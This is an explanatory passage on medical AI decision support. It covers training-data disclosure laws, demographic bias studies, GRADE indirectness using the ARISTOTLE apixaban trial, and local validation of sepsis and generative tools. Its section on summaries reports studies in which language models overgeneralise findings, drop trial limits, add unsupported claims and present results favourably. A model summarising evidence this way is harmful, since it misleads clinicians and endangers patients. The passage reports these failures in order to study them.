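Two laws now require developers to publish information about training data. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, the kind that most medical chatbots build on. A company that puts such a model on the European market must publish a summary of the model's training content, using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025.

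The template has three parts. The company first gives general information, such as the types of data, their approximate size and the languages. It then lists its sources, including the main public datasets and, for text it scraped from the web, the top 10 per cent of domains by volume. Smaller companies may list fewer. The last part covers how the company processed the data, including how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The size bands are very wide. One runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3, trained on 5.9 trillion, would fall in the same band as a model trained on 2 billion.

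Models released since August 2, 2025, must already comply, and older ones have until August 2, 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers generative AI systems that are offered to the public there and were released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets that includes the sources or owners, the number of data points (or a range), the collection period, and whether the data contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text. The statute sets no penalty of its own. Its definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff, so the law may not cover a tool built only for them.

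Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on.

Neither law requires counts of patients. A summary might list a government health website, an archive of medical papers and a licensed set of hospital records, and a reader would still not know how many women over 75 were in any of them. The laws do help indirectly when a summary names a public set of hospital records, because a buyer can then look up that set's documentation, which may give ages and diagnoses. A buyer can't do this for a private set listed only as "licensed health data".

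### Why developers withhold it

Companies give several reasons for saying little, and the arguments aren't equally good for every kind of information.

Wan and colleagues note that lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing what they trained on, and that Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. This argument against disclosure is strongest for lists of sources, because a company that names a pirated library gives copyright holders evidence against it. But the age distribution of patients in a licensed set of records would be of little use in a copyright suit.

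Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and a rival could learn something from an exact list of sources and the share of the data that came from each. Alderman and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with commercial interests, but argue that a descriptive summary is still valuable when the dataset stays private. A table of patients by age and kidney function reveals much less about how to build the model than the list of sources would.

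Privacy is a serious concern for small groups. If a table shows one woman over 100 with a rare disease at a named hospital, her neighbours may recognise her. The usual solution is to publish totals instead of individual records and to merge small groups. However, members of a group merged into "other" can no longer find out whether their group was in the data.

Wan and colleagues argue that industry-wide pressures can't explain why IBM met every indicator on data while others met almost none, and conclude that much of the secrecy is a choice. Their argument is largely persuasive, although IBM had less at stake. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and it sells mainly to businesses.

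Some developers don't know whom their training data represent. Web pages don't come with the ages of the people they describe, and licensed old records may be poorly documented. STANDING Together recommends that these developers say what they don't know and explain why. A statement such as "we don't know the ethnicity of 40 per cent of these patients" is more useful to a buyer than a general assurance of diversity.

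### Counting groups in the text

If the training text is public, researchers can count who appears in it. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, did this for The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. They took 89 diseases and ranked demographic groups for each disease in up to three ways:

1. In the text, they counted how often a word for the disease appeared near a word for the group, within at most 250 tokens.
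2. In the models, they measured how likely each model found ten sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and averaged the scores.
3. In reality, they used rates from a US government health survey, which were available for only 15 of the diseases.

To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of groups and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

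τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Five groups make ten pairs. If eight pairs are in the same order in both rankings and two are reversed, tau is 0.6. If five are reversed, tau is 0, the value expected by chance.

White people were the most frequently mentioned racial or ethnic group for 87 of the 89 diseases. Pacific Islanders and Indigenous people were consistently the least mentioned, although Indigenous people often had the highest disease rates in the survey. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the survey's, both for Pythia and Mamba, model families trained only on The Pile, and for models with other training data, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. None of these other models had a correlation above 0.33, and their median was −0.05.

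More surprisingly, the models' rankings of demographic groups often differed from those in their own training text. *Cross-Care* says in its introduction that differences in the text align with the models' scores, but in its results it calls the agreement on the top-ranked racial or ethnic group "generally poor". In The Pile, Indigenous people ranked second from bottom for 86 diseases, whereas Pythia and Mamba put Hispanic people there for nearly all of them. The racial and ethnic rankings matched well only at the very bottom, where both the text and the models placed Pacific Islanders. For gender, the larger models followed the text less closely than the smaller ones.

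Two features of the method make these results less clear than they look. The researchers couldn't separate different meanings of a word at this scale, so "white blood cells" could count as a mention of white people. The sentence about who patients "usually" are is also about each group's share of patients, not the rate of disease within each group. A disease might affect 100 in every 10,000 white people and 200 in every 10,000 Indigenous people. In a country with 190 million white people and 3 million Indigenous people, it would then have 1.9 million white patients and 60,000 Indigenous ones. A model that agreed that patients are usually white would be right, but it would be scored as wrong against a ranking by rates. Some of the ten sentences may avoid this problem, but it probably explains part of the mismatch.

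The models are also old, and newer ones may reflect disease rates more accurately, but later work supports the finding that training data are a poor guide to a model's behaviour. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) introduced a collection of 89 billion tokens of health text and compared models trained on it with models trained on general web text. In opioid prescribing tasks, the patient's demographic group affected all the models' answers, but in different and often unpredictable ways. Models trained on the health text still overprescribed for some ethnic groups, including American Indians and Alaska Natives, and underprescribed for elderly patients.

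### Probing a closed model from outside

Outsiders cannot count words in training data that a company has not disclosed. Because OpenAI had not published its training data, *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compared GPT-4's answers with datasets that developers commonly use. This comparison can suggest where a bias came from, but it depends on those datasets resembling the data OpenAI used.

A hospital can probe the model's behaviour directly, with nothing more than a chat window or an API:

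- **Invent patients.** Ask for a typical patient with atrial fibrillation and severe kidney disease 200 times, in separate sessions, and record the age and sex of each. If 20 per cent are women over 75, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. If the hospital's own register has 35 per cent, the model's picture of the disease clearly differs from the hospital's patients.
- **Change one attribute.** Keep the medical facts the same, vary only the patient's ethnicity or income, and compare the recommendations. TechTarget describes a large study of this kind from Mount Sinai in New York, in which nine models produced 1.7 million outputs from 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real.
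- **Change the local conventions.** British laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, so the woman's 2.1 mg/dL becomes 186. If the model gives her a different dose, it handles one country's notes less well than another's.

With open models, researchers can run a finer version of the second probe by measuring small changes in the probability of a sentence. Chen and colleagues left out models available only through an API because most providers don't supply the necessary scores.

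Such results do not reliably show that the training data contained few older women. For The Pile, the researchers knew both the text and the models' scores, and the two often disagreed. Later training can also change the pattern. The fine-tuned versions of Llama 2's largest model leaned more towards women and less towards Black people than the original did. The results also varied with the language of the question, as Qwen favoured Asian patients in English and Chinese but Black patients in Spanish and French. Whatever the cause, a probe is useful because it shows how the finished product treats a description of a patient.

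Asking the model whom its training data represent is the least useful way to find out. The model has no access to a list of its training documents, so its answer will be a plausible description of what such data usually contain.

### Why a group's share doesn't settle how well the model serves it

Training data with too few examples of a group can do harm. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm for detecting sudden kidney injury that worked less well for women because its training data contained too few of them. Such problems led Steinbrook (2024), in *Testimony before the FDA’s Center for Devices and Radiological Health*, to demand on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen that training databases reflect the patients a product will serve.

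Matching the population's proportions isn't enough for rare groups. If one atrial fibrillation patient in 200 is a woman over 75 with severe kidney disease, a perfectly representative set of 10,000 records contains only 50 such women. A developer that wants the model to learn from them should include more than their share, which would make the dataset less representative.

A group can also get worse recommendations when the training data include many of its members. The best-known case is an American algorithm that chose which patients should receive extra care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Adding more Black patients with the same spending records would have reinforced the error, but changing the quantity it predicted did help. Faulty measurements cause similar problems.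 Pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through a finger, overestimate it in people with darker skin, and a model trained on their readings learns the error.

A model may do well for a group that is rare in its training data if the same medical rule applies to everyone. For example, a model that applies the formula for creatinine clearance correctly can do so for a woman of 79 even if most of its examples were men of 60. A shortage of patients like her in the data is a much bigger problem when the question is whether apixaban's benefits outweigh its risks at her level of kidney function, because the answer may depend on how kidney failure changes the drug's effects.

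For these reasons, a description of the training data is most useful for deciding where to look for errors. If the company can't say how many women over 75 with a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min were among its 12,000 patients, the hospital should prioritize such women when it picks cases for its own test.

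## Comparing the evidence with the patient at hand

Developers rarely disclose who is represented in their training data, but a doctor can find out in a few minutes who was in a cited trial. The ARISTOTLE report gives the age, sex, weight and kidney function of its 18,201 patients. Checking the wording of a citation shows that a finding is true of those patients, but the doctor still has to judge how far it applies to the 79-year-old woman.

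GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, has a method for making this comparison. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the question a doctor is asking and the best evidence available. GRADE users write the question in four parts, known as PICO. In this case, the population is people of about 80 with atrial fibrillation and severe kidney disease, the intervention is apixaban, the comparison is warfarin, and the outcomes are stroke, major bleeding and death. They then describe the study in the same four parts. If a difference between the two would probably change the size of the effect, they lower their rating of the evidence by one level, for example from high certainty to moderate, or occasionally by two.

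### Reading the cited study

A doctor can make the comparison by looking up six things:

1. **Who was eligible.** The inclusion and exclusion criteria are in the methods section. ARISTOTLE's abstract doesn't mention that the trial excluded people with severe kidney disease.
2. **Who enrolled.** Criteria may allow patients who hardly ever joined. Guyatt and colleagues count a study as direct evidence only for the people who took part, and the first table of a trial report usually describes them.
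3. **The comparison.** A drug can look good because the alternative was a placebo, an outdated treatment or a poor dose.
4. **The setting.** Hospitals differ in how closely they monitor patients and in what other care they provide.
5. **The date.** The enrolment dates matter more than the year of publication.
6. **The outcomes.** These include how the researchers defined each outcome and how long they followed patients.

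The limits should come from the trial report itself, because later accounts can change them. In ARISTOTLE, the criteria for a lower dose included a weight of 60 kg or less and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The review *Recent advances in the understanding and management of atrial fibrillation* lists them as a weight under 60 kg and a creatinine over 1.5 mg/dL. A patient at exactly 60 kg and 1.5 mg/dL would therefore meet both criteria as defined in the trial, but neither as listed in the review.

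### ARISTOTLE and the woman of 79

Suppose again that she weighs 65 kg and has a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL, which gives a creatinine clearance of about 22 mL/min. The trial details come from Granger and colleagues, and the patient's details are invented.

| | ARISTOTLE | Her case |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function required | Creatinine no higher than 2.5 mg/dL and clearance of at least 25 mL/min | Creatinine 2.1, clearance 22 |
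| Kidney function of those enrolled | 83% above 50 mL/min, 15% above 30 and up to 50, 1.5% at 30 or below | 22 mL/min |
| Age | Median 70; 31% were 75 or over | 79 |
| Sex | 35% women | Woman |
| Weight | Median 82 kg | 65 kg |
| Apixaban dose | 5 mg twice daily; 2.5 mg for about 5% of patients | 2.5 mg twice daily, under the label |
| Alternative | Warfarin, in the target range for a median of 66% of the time | Warfarin, another newer drug, or no blood thinner |
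| Setting | 1,034 sites in 39 countries | One clinic |
| Date | Enrolment from December 2006 to April 2010 | 2026 |
| Outcomes | Stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body, major bleeding, death; median follow-up 1.8 years | The same, over the rest of her life |

She would not have qualified for the trial because her creatinine clearance is too low, even though her creatinine alone met the entry criteria. At 73 kg, her clearance would have been 25 and she could have joined. A system that has her creatinine but not her weight therefore can't determine whether the trial covers people like her.

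"Apixaban caused fewer strokes and less major bleeding than warfarin" is therefore a correct statement with a correct citation, but it describes people whose kidneys worked better than hers. Only 270 of them had a clearance of 30 or below. If they had strokes at the same rate as other patients with reduced kidney function, they would have had about 12, far fewer than the 448 strokes or clots elsewhere that Granger and colleagues had planned for to make their main comparison reliable.

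The analysis by kidney function combined these 270 patients with those whose clearance was between 30 and 50, for a total of 3,017. A model could truthfully write that apixaban caused less bleeding in patients with "moderate or severe" kidney impairment, but the doctor couldn't tell from that sentence that nine in ten of them had only moderate impairment.

The dose is a second mismatch. If she had been eligible for the trial, she would have met only one of its three criteria for the lower dose and would have received 5 mg, but the manufacturer's label gives 2.5 mg at her clearance. The trial's results come almost entirely from people taking twice the dose she would take. Failing kidneys remove the drug more slowly, which may make up for the smaller dose, but ARISTOTLE didn't test this in patients like her. Labels change and can differ between countries, so her doctor needs the current local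 one.

ARISTOTLE also had no untreated group. It can help a doctor choose between apixaban and warfarin, but it can't show whether a woman with failing kidneys does better on apixaban than on no blood thinner. Because she has a high risk of both stroke and bleeding, whether to take a blood thinner at all may be the harder question for her.

### Which differences matter

No patient matches a trial exactly, so a doctor who insisted on an exact match would have almost no evidence to use. Even a trial's entry criteria can exclude many patients seen in routine care. *Comparison of oral anticoagulants for stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* used British medical records to imitate the ARISTOTLE trial. Of 73,843 patients on apixaban, 41,487 (56 per cent) met the trial's criteria. The patients on apixaban had a median age of 78, eight years older than in the trial, and 47 per cent were women.

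Guyatt and colleagues reply that a difference matters only if it is likely to change the effect. They consider differences in population the least likely to do so, because the relative effect of a treatment (the proportion by which it reduces a risk) is usually similar in different groups of people. They are more concerned about differences in the intervention, such as its dose or how many patients took it.

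The comparison treatment is an even bigger worry, particularly for new drugs. Guyatt and colleagues cite a review of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Seven began enrolling patients after another trial had shown that a different treatment worked better than the one given to the control group. Outcomes are the most likely to mislead, since many studies measure a substitute for what patients care about, such as bone density, which a drug can raise without preventing fractures.

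ARISTOTLE counted strokes, serious bleeds and deaths, which are relevant outcomes for this woman. Her age and sex are minor problems in applying the results to her, because the trial included 5,678 people aged 75 or over and 6,416 women, and the relative reductions in stroke and bleeding didn't differ significantly by age or sex.

Her kidney disease is harder to judge. Guyatt and colleagues list kidney disease among the population differences that seldom justify a lower rating. But that general rule doesn't hold when there is a specific reason to expect a different effect. Their example is antibody treatment for Covid-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths, but the omicron variant had an altered spike protein, the part of the virus that the antibodies bind to. Laboratory tests showed that the antibodies worked much less well against omicron, and a guideline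 panel recommended strongly against them without waiting for new trials.

Apixaban's advantage over warfarin in major bleeding was greater in patients with moderate or severe kidney impairment than in the others (P = 0.03 for the difference). One might expect the advantage to shrink as the kidneys fail, because they remove about a quarter of the drug. Patients with worse kidney function did bleed more on apixaban, with 3.2 per cent of those with moderate or severe impairment having a major bleed each year, against 1.5 per cent of those with normal function. But bleeding rose even more steeply on warfarin.

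*Core GRADE 3* (2025) gives criteria for judging whether to believe a result like this. The comparison was made within one trial, which counts in the finding's favour. But a P value of 0.03 is weak evidence when researchers examine many subgroups, and ARISTOTLE had 21 defined in advance. About one in 20 such tests gives a value below 0.05 by chance alone.

Lowering the certainty by one level seems reasonable for this patient, whose clearance is 22. She is only just below the trial's limit, and apixaban's advantage over warfarin showed no sign of shrinking in the trial as kidney function declined. Her risk of bleeding is still probably higher than the trial's average on either drug. A patient with a clearance of 12 would differ much more from the people in the trial, and the label doesn't recommend the drug below 15.

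### Carrying an effect over to a different risk

Even if the relative effect is the same for everyone, the benefit is larger for people at higher risk. *Core GRADE 1* therefore advises considering relative and absolute effects separately when framing the question. If the risk ratio is the risk with the new treatment divided by the risk with the alternative, then

events prevented = baseline risk × (1 − risk ratio)

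The baseline risk is the patient's risk with the alternative treatment. With an invented risk ratio of 0.75:

| Baseline risk | Risk with the new treatment | Events prevented per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 1 |
| 8% | 6% | 2 |

The ARISTOTLE trial shows the same pattern in real patients. Granger and colleagues grouped them by CHADS₂ score, an index of stroke risk that ranged from 1 to 6 in the trial. The table gives yearly rates of stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body.

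| CHADS₂ score | Warfarin | Apixaban | Fewer events per 1,000 patients a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 2 |
| 3 or more | 2.8% | 1.9% | 9 |

The relative reduction didn't differ significantly between the three groups, but the absolute benefit was over four times as large for the high-risk patients. An answer that quotes only the trial's overall reduction of 21 per cent leaves out both this difference and the uncertainty in the estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 34 per cent, so for every 1,000 patients with a yearly risk of 4 per cent (an invented figure), the drug could prevent from 2 to 14 events a year.

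To do this calculation for the 79-year-old woman, her doctor needs a baseline risk from similar patients who take warfarin. A registry or the hospital's own records may provide it. The average risk in ARISTOTLE would probably be too low.

### When the ratio does not hold

Sometimes the relative effect itself changes with the patient. In ARISTOTLE, 6.4 per cent of warfarin patients with moderate or severe kidney impairment had a major bleed each year. Applying the trial's overall ratio of 0.69 to that figure predicts 4.4 per cent with apixaban, but the actual rate was 3.2 per cent. If the difference in relative effect between the kidney groups is real, the usual calculation understated the benefit for these patients. It could just as well overstate the benefit for another drug or group.

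The ratio can also fail when the extra risk has a different cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a patient's 8 per cent risk of stroke comes from clots formed in the heart and half from diseased arteries in the brain, and that a drug prevents a quarter of the first kind and none of the second. It would prevent 1 stroke per 100 such patients, instead of the 2 expected if it prevented a quarter of all strokes. ARISTOTLE gives a reason to look at the kinds of stroke separately, because apixaban halved strokes caused by bleeding compared with warfarin, but its effect on the remaining strokes, most of them due to blocked arteries, was small (0.97 per cent a year against 1.05 on warfarin) and could have been chance. A model that writes "apixaban prevents clots better than warfarin" is therefore giving the wrong reason for the drug's better results.

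For harms, a risk ratio above 1 cannot apply to people whose baseline risk is very high. A ratio of 1.5, for example, would turn a baseline risk of 80 per cent into 120 per cent, which is impossible.

### When nobody has studied patients like hers

If a search finds no good direct evidence, Guyatt and colleagues advise deliberately looking for indirect evidence and lowering its rating where necessary. They describe a review of artificial heart valves in patients on dialysis. Mechanical valves require long-term warfarin, but the studies comparing bleeding between mechanical and tissue valves were very weak, so the reviewers turned to five trials of warfarin against placebo in other kinds of patients. Warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding in those trials. After lowering the rating for indirectness, the reviewers still had moderate certainty that mechanical valves would cause more bleeding.

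Evidence about a drug's harms often applies to other diseases better than evidence about its benefits. A steroid may help in one disease and fail in another, but its side effects will probably be similar in both, so data from a common disease can be useful for a rare one. Those data are a less reliable guide when the patient's kidney function changes how much of the drug stays in her blood.

Observational data come closest to the 79-year-old woman in age and kidney function. *Renal function and adverse clinical events in anticoagulated patients with atrial fibrillation* used a registry of 10,594 patients. The 222 with a clearance below 30 had a median age of 81, and 56 per cent were women. But only 62 took apixaban, while 114 took warfarin or a similar drug. Doctors had chosen the drug, perhaps based on each patient's frailty, so a difference in outcomes might reflect that choice. The registry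 is better suited to estimating her baseline risk than to comparing the drugs.

In this situation, a model could tell her doctor: "Apixaban caused fewer strokes and less major bleeding than warfarin in a large trial. The trial excluded patients with a clearance below 25 mL/min, and hers is 22." This is better than writing that there is no evidence, which a model should not do. Guyatt and colleagues point out that guideline panels make this mistake, for instance when they overlook trials in adults because their question is about children. They also cite a study in which most recommendations labelled "expert opinion" rested on indirect evidence.

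### Summaries that drop the limits

Models often leave out the second of those sentences. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things instead of those studied, used the present tense ("reduces" for "reduced"), or recommended an action.

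One of the abstracts reported that two doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also reported no effect on body-mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the doses, the 26 weeks or the placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries had broad conclusions, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 46 of DeepSeek's. Claude models stayed closest to the originals, with 19 to 40. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies increased the number for most of them. DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Making the models' word choice less random reduced broad conclusions.

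For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those experts had written for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. This odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the frequencies. If 20 per cent of the experts' summaries were broad, for example, about 55 per cent of the models' would be, which is nearly three times the share.

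These counts overstate the danger to patients in one way, because a change from "reduced" to "reduces" misleads few doctors. But they may also understate it, because the coding would not flag a summary that keeps the past tense and mentions "patients with atrial fibrillation" but leaves out the kidney limit. It also would not flag a summary that faithfully repeats ARISTOTLE's abstract, which does not mention the limit.

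Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025. The newer models in their study mostly did worse than the older ones, but that trend may not have continued. Generalising from a few models to "AI" is as suspect as generalising from a few patients to all patients, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5 per cent of abstracts on AI evaluation do this. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a more recent test of trial summaries, found that its three models regularly added claims that were not in the trial record and tended to present results favourably.

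### Whether answers fit the person in the question

A faithful summary doesn't help if the search found a study of people unlike the patient. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), a test of an assistant for maternal health, notes that a passage that correctly answers the question it was written for can still be wrong for the user's stage of life. Adding details about the patient doesn't necessarily help the search. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, the top passage was irrelevant for 82 per cent of exam-style questions, which contain long case histories, compared with 63 per cent of questions from patients.

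One remedy is for software to rewrite the question in PICO form before it searches, as in *PICOs-RAG* (2025). In one of the paper's examples, ordinary retrieval returned the case of a 69-year-old man with pneumonia for a question about a blocked nose. For the 79-year-old woman, the software could also run a separate search on the fact most likely to limit the evidence, such as "apixaban creatinine clearance below 25".

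Automated fact-checkers, like the search, can rely on evidence about the general population for a claim about a subgroup, such as pregnant women. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) classify this as a separate kind of error in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*. They tested checkers on answers about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had marked the false statements. With the best search method, GPT-5.4 identified only 26 per cent of these statements as contradicted by the evidence. Treating every claim with missing or conflicting evidence as an error raised this to 56 per cent, but more than half of the flags were then false alarms.

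Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested whether models adapt a rule to the patient. They wrote 467 multiple-choice questions from published drug-safety recommendations. Some presented a fixed case, while others came in linked versions that differed in one fact, such as age or kidney function, which changed whether the recommendation applied. Across 28 models, average accuracy was 63.6 per cent on the fixed cases and 45.1 per cent on the altered ones. The models got both versions right in only 20 per cent of pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48 per cent.

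The 28 models averaged about 58 per cent accuracy when the new fact triggered a warning, but 37 per cent when it made a warning unnecessary. They often mentioned the new fact in their written reasons but gave the same answer as before. Such a model might recommend the lower dose of apixaban to a woman whose kidneys are healthy, leaving her with less protection from stroke.

An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right set of options, and part of the gap may be due to harder questions. The models also had to recall the recommendations, so a product that retrieves the drug label could do better, but it would still have to detect that the rule in the label doesn't apply.

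## Testing the system on the patients one treats

A hospital needs local validation, which means testing the system on cases from the place where it will be used, to find out how often the system gives its patients the right advice. The hospital can't learn this from the vendor, even if the vendor discloses everything about the product, including who was in the training data and how the product did in tests. How often the advice is right also depends on local facts the vendor may not know, such as the abbreviations doctors use, the tests they order and the drugs the pharmacy stocks.

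*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a GPT-4o-based tool used in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. In one patient's notes, the tool misread "FGC" ("fair general condition") as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where lower readings are normal. A buyer could hardly have predicted either error from a description of the training data.

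### A sepsis model in different hospitals

The best-known example of the problem is a predictive model, not a generative one. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, released a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They measured its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

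Epic had reported much better results and disputed the study. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. A member of the research team says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. Across several outside tests, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

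In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each fine-tuned it. It did better than the first version at every site, but its performance still varied widely from site to site.

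| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own tests at three sites had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, which was a fair estimate. But a hospital couldn't use that figure to choose its alert threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases.

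The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and before a blood count was available, so the researchers left them out. If the model caught 60 per cent of the rest, it caught only about 42 per cent of all sepsis patients there.

### Why a flag means less where the condition is rare

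MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but sepsis was rarer there than at Oregon or Emory, so a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis.

Imagine a tool that flags patients whose apixaban dose is too high. Its sensitivity is 85 per cent, meaning that it flags 85 per cent of the patients who need a lower dose. Its specificity is also 85 per cent, so it correctly leaves 85 per cent of the others alone. A kidney clinic and a general practice each run it on 1,000 patients:

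| | Kidney clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a lower dose | 200 (20%) | 40 (4%) |
| Correct flags | 170 | 34 |
| False alarms | 120 | 144 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 59% | 19% |

The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. At MetroHealth, sensitivity was 60 per cent and specificity 96 per cent. If sepsis had been as common there as at Oregon, about half of the flags would have been correct instead of a fifth.

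A hospital can put its own prevalence into the formula before it buys a system. The result is only an estimate, because sensitivity and specificity also change with the patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the sepsis model did worse at the two specialist referral centres, where patients were more complex and more of them developed sepsis late in their stay. The formula also applies to a generative model when its advice amounts to a yes or no, such as whether to refer a patient urgently.

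### Generative systems at new sites

Fewer researchers have tested generative systems outside the place where they were developed. One of the larger tests was of HemaGuide, which recommends treatments for blood cancers using guidelines and about 2,000 past cases. In *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (2026), Zoller, Kalz and colleagues compared its advice with the decisions of tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. The advice matched the boards' decisions in 81.8 per cent of 555 cases from a second academic hospital, and for 82.8 per cent of 64 consecutive patients in a one-month trial.

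These results are encouraging, but the 555 cases covered 47 diseases, an average of about 12 cases each. Agreement with a board also doesn't prove the advice was right, since the board can be wrong.

The Kenyan study shows why a test needs more than one measure of quality. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of the tool's responses and judged 99 per cent consistent with local guidelines, but they found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses, or 7.8 per cent. Only 14 responses had failed the guideline check, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful ones had passed it. Clinicians adopted this advice fully or partly in 67 cases, though follow-up found no patient who was hurt. The tool also reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 cases.

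Systems often perform worse at new sites than at the original one. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review, found that accuracy was higher on developers' own data than on outside data. But generative systems may do better than the sepsis model suggests. In a study of emergency triage, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026), Lee, Shang and colleagues found that language models were more robust than conventional machine learning when the data changed or had gaps.

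### How to run a local test

A hospital can run its own test in five steps:

1. Write down the decision, the patients and the lowest acceptable result before seeing any output.
2. Draw recent local cases, either at random or consecutively.
3. Run the system on them without showing the output to anyone who is treating the patients.
4. Have clinicians grade each recommendation and its citations against a written standard.
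5. Report the results overall and for each important group, with the number of cases.

For the blood-thinner product, the decision might be "which drug and dose to give an adult with atrial fibrillation at a clinic visit". The hospital should draw the cases itself, because a vendor may pick easy ones and doctors tend to remember unusual ones. Each case should contain only what the doctor knew before making the decision, because the model can copy the prescription if the notes already include it.

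Hiding the output keeps it from influencing the decisions that the test measures. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not hide the sepsis alerts because their hospitals relied on them for care. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures. An alert could have prompted a doctor to place those orders, which would have made the alert look correct.

Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a silent test of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the software stored its predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that a live test like this also shows whether the data arrive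 on time. For the 79-year-old woman, it would show whether her weight reaches the software before the doctor asks about the dose. A hospital running such a test should decide in advance what to do if the hidden output reveals a dangerous mistake in a patient's care.

Graders need to know which guideline takes priority when two disagree. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a German study of head and neck cancer, ranked the guidelines for its models, with the German one first, the European one second, and the American one only as a supplement. A hospital can give its graders a similar ranking.

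Reviewers also shouldn't know whether a doctor or a model wrote the advice. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 visits, whose diagnoses and orders came from one of two models or from the actual visit. The researchers decided beforehand that a difference of up to one disagreement per visit would count as equivalent. Including doctors' decisions lets the hospital compare the model's error rate with the doctors' own, and a rate of 8 per cent looks better if the doctors' is 12.

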